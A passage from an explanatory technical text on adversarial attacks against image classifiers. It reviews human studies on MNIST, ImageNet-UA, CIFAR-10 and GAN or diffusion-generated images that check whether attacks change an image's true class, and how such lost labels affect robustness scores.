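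The main experiments used MNIST, the only image dataset for which developers had trained networks that resist large Lp changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often at least 70% of labellers agreed on a new label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

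| Limit on the change | Method | Digits that changed class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (about 26 on average) | program | 55 |
| L∞, 0.3 | program | 21 |
| L∞, 0.3 | by hand | 26 |
| L∞, 0.4 | program | 37 |
| L∞, 0.4 | by hand | 88 |

(For the few-pixel attack, the paper also counts 34 digits that kept their label and 18 without agreement. With the 55, that makes 107 out of 100, so one of the counts must be wrong.)

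Robust networks did worse than an ordinary one on the digits that had changed class. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the ordinary network's predictions matched people's new label on 33% of these digits, while those of the network Mądry and colleagues had trained for exactly that budget matched on none. These figures come from a few dozen digits at most, but the pattern held for every defence in the study.

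For one of the networks, a proof shows that no L∞ change of up to 0.4 can alter the label it gives to 87% of test digits. On the 100 digits the program altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same, and for many of these digits the label should have changed.

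Tramèr and colleagues explain why such a network still does well on ordinary tests. A dataset of tidy, centred digits contains shortcuts that still work after large changes to the image. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, though it would be a poor one for handwriting in general. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the networks agree with people more often, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

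An L∞ budget of 0.4 is about 25 times the usual 4/255 on ImageNet, and no ImageNet network resists changes that large. But attacks may start to change what an image shows well below 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and another in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. The early edition's L∞ networks were trained at budgets of up to 32/255, and their mUAR fell at 16/255 and 32/255. At those budgets, some training images may no longer have shown their labeled class, which would have taught the networks wrong labels. Nobody seems to have tested this.

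### Four raters per image

Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study of their eight core attacks at the medium size that UA2 uses. Four raters saw each image and either chose a class from a list or marked it as too corrupted, and the majority vote decided. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 images per row. The last column below is 100 minus the other two, and covers votes for a wrong class and, presumably, votes without a majority.

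| Images | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| JPEG | 93.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Gabor | 93.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Pixel | 92.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Elastic | 92.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Wood | 91.4 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Snow | 90.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Glitch | 80.2 | 16.0 | 3.8 |

The paper reports that people classify 91.2% of attacked images correctly on average, although its eight rows average 90.8%. Either figure is only four or five points below their accuracy on clean images, while even the best networks lose more than 50 points. Most of the attacks therefore leave the class visible. The exception is Glitch, which removes the image's colour and shifts the channels in bands. Human accuracy on the other seven attacks varies by at most 3.4 points, and some of that could be chance, with 500 images per row.

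Raters chose a wrong class for between 5.6% and 6.8% of images under five of the attacks, but for only 0.4% of clean images. So warps, snow and wood grain sometimes misled raters instead of leaving them unable to answer. The split between wrong classes and images marked as corrupted is uncertain, because raters marked clean photographs as corrupted more often than they did warped ones.

Several features of the study made the task easier for people. Kaufmann and colleagues told the raters that one of the listed labels was present and asked them to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary. Choosing from a list is also easier than naming an object unaided, because a vague outline may be enough to rule out the alternatives. The paper gives the list's length as 200 classes in one place and 100 in another, while the networks in the main results choose among 1,000. However, raters spent only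 about four seconds on each image, and some might have done better with more time.

The paper doesn't name the network that the attacks targeted, and attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to make much more visible changes. If the study used an ordinary network, people's accuracy on images built against an adversarially trained one could be lower than the table shows. The much smaller test by Zimmerli and colleagues, in which six people kept above 93% accuracy on masked pictures, avoids this problem because the masks were the same for every network.

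### Correcting a score for lost labels

DINOv2 has 17.7% accuracy under the glitch attack. Suppose that all the glitch images marked as corrupted, 16.0% of the total, have really lost their class, and that DINOv2 mislabelled every one of them. Its correct answers then all come from the other 84% of images, and its accuracy on those is

17.7 / 0.84 ≈ 21.1%

DINOv2's corrected accuracy is at most about 21%, and it would be lower if the model gave the original label for some of the corrupted images. Even at 21%, DINOv2 would mislabel nearly four in five of the valid images, so invalid images don't explain the gap between its accuracy and people's.

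A rough version of the same correction works for the whole suite. These scores are a network's accuracy under each attack divided by the raters' accuracy under that attack, averaged over the attacks.

| Network | UA2 | UA2 relative to raters |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 27.7 | 30.4 |
| ViT-Base, L∞ at 4/255 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50, L2 at 5 | 13.9 | 15.3 |

The scores rise by about a tenth and the ranking stays the same. For DINOv2, lost labels add little uncertainty compared with plain PGD, which may have overstated the model's UA2 by 15 points or more.

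### A ceiling below 100% on CIFAR-10

Attacked images that no longer show their labelled class matter more when a network is already good, because they make up a larger share of its remaining errors. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a Wide ResNet with 366 million weights on 500 million CIFAR-like images, most of them synthetic. The network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the research group then labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that still fooled it, as did OpenAI's GPT-4, which accepts images.

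The three people labelled about 64% of the fooling images correctly on average, roughly 25 points lower than on the same images before the attack. The paper assumes they would have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, and so estimates the human ceiling on the whole set at 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the fooling images correctly, which gives 85.31% by the same method.

A separate calculation points to a similar limit. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to their loss under attack:

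L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. For synthetic images of perfect quality, the fit gives E = 0.48. A second fitted line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L, converts this loss to an accuracy of about 90%. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors.

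The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but the formula extrapolates a long way from networks with at most about 74% accuracy. The human figure measures how often the class was still visible in images built to fool one network. It isn't people's own robust accuracy, because nobody optimised the images to fool people.

Bartoldson and colleagues separated hard images from invalid ones by counting an image as valid if at least two of the four raters (including GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images the network got wrong (about 28%) were invalid, which is 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer because the attack had added convincing features of another animal or object. In the rest, people could no longer make out any class clearly.

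| Test images | Network | People (estimated) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71 | 90.46 | 16.75 |
| 9,273 without the invalid ones | 79.49 | 96.46 | 16.97 |

Removing the invalid images adds almost six points to both the network's score and the human score, so the gap between them hardly changes. Because some images are invalid, 100% is the wrong target on this benchmark. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the three human raters belonged to the team that ran the study and knew the dataset well.

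Nobody labelled the 7,371 images on which the network's answer matched the original label. Some of them may also have changed class, and the network's answers on those would be invariance errors. Adversarial training makes such errors more likely, because its attacks can produce invalid images too. In one example, ten steps of PGD turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and adversarial training would still teach the network to answer "horse".

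The share of invalid images may be lower on ImageNet at 4/255, where the perturbation budget is half as large and the images are much bigger. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on hardened networks can also fool people on ImageNet, but say the effect on other benchmarks needs further study.

### Images built by generative models

An attacker can also create a new picture instead of altering an existing one. There is then no original label to rely on, and the attacker has to show that the picture belongs to the class it was meant to show. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn random numbers into realistic images. Their generator g takes a list z of m random numbers and an intended class y_s. The attack searches for the z that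 minimises

−log f(y_t | g(z, y_s)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y_s | g(z, y_s))

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards a wrong class y_t. The second keeps z close to a random starting point z⁰, so that the attack doesn't produce the same image every time. The third uses a separate classifier c to check that the image still shows y_s. *AT-GAN* (2019) explains that an image can pass this check and still look unrealistic to people. The attack therefore also needs human checks.

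Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label each image, with the option of answering that it showed no class, and took the majority vote. On real MNIST digits, the vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time. They then built 1,000 images per digit against each of two networks with certified defences. Every image fooled its network by design, but the vote matched the intended digit in only 86.6% of the images for one network and 88.8% for the other. For the digit 1, the figures were 48.3% and 57.3%. Without the human check, the attack's success rate would have been reported as 100%, although workers did not see the intended digit in about one image in eight.

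On handwritten digits, photographed digits and faces, the basic attack succeeded against adversarially trained networks on 84% to 91% of images after the same check. Song and colleagues chose these tasks partly because workers can label them easily. CIFAR-10 or ImageNet classes would leave more room for disagreement.

Later attacks used similar checks. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) describes a GAN tuned to fool a particular network. An attack counts as a success only if the network gives the attacker's chosen wrong label and workers see the intended class. To limit the cost, workers labelled images for only one of the attacked networks. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), a stronger generator made 4,800 pictures in twelve classes, mostly scenes, and the majority of three workers chose the right class for 99.2% of them.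 The rate was 99.7% for attacks that changed fine detail and 98.7% for attacks that changed the overall style, which made a few pictures unrecognisable. The error rate was lower than in Song's study, possibly because the generator was better, but the two tests also used different classes.

Since 2023, attackers have increasingly used diffusion models. A typical attack compresses a photograph into a short code, changes the code slightly to fool the network, and decodes it into a new picture. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers check the results of these attacks and of attacks that change colour. Some researchers did not check image quality, and several who studied diffusion attacks relied only on automated scores, which predict human judgement poorly. Others used human raters but left out basics such as attention checks or a calculation of how many raters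 they needed.

Fazlija and colleagues then ran their own study of three diffusion attacks and three colour attacks, collecting over 34,000 ratings from 346 people. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test, since most of these attacks alter colours. Contrary to a common claim for such attacks, none of the six produced imperceptible changes. But the raters judged whether a picture looked modified, not what it showed, and a visibly edited picture can still show the same object.

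The same paper's definition requires that people's most common label stays the same, and separately that their average rating of how modified the image looks rises by no more than a set tolerance. Adding snow or wood grain can meet the first condition but not the second. Nobody seems to have published an independent count of how often diffusion attacks change the class, so the available error rates, from about 1% to 13%, come from the attackers' own studies of older generators.

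### Raters, distances, budgets and human scores

Asking human raters is the most direct way to check whether an attack has changed what an image shows, and it needn't be expensive. At the five cents per label that Kaufmann and colleagues paid, four raters on 500 images for each of eight attacks would cost $800. But attacks optimised against a different network produce different images, so a careful tester would have to pay for new labels for every network. Language models could reduce the cost by screening images first. In Fazlija and colleagues' study, GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered images for four of the six attacks. GPT-4's low score on Bartoldson's images suggests that such models can't yet replace people for judging an image's class.

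A perceptual distance such as LPIPS could keep attacks within a range where labels rarely change, without having people rate every image, but it can't remove the problem entirely. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

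Smaller budgets are the simplest remedy. In the later suite, only the glitch attack clearly needs one. It already has a low setting of 0.03, though the human study did not cover it. But smaller budgets also exclude harmless changes and make the test easier, and they do not prevent invariance errors. On MNIST, even networks trained at L∞ budgets below 0.1 were more prone to these errors than undefended networks.

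Scoring networks against human accuracy keeps the difficult images and corrects the target score. The correction matters on a benchmark such as CIFAR-10, where the best networks are close to the ceiling, but it changes little on ImageNet-UA, where the best score is below 30. Like the other three remedies, it doesn't test whether a network has learned to ignore real changes. That would require pictures that people agree have changed class, such as the goldfinch replaced by a pineapple, and a count of how often the network gives the new label. Neither edition of ImageNet-UA includes such a test.
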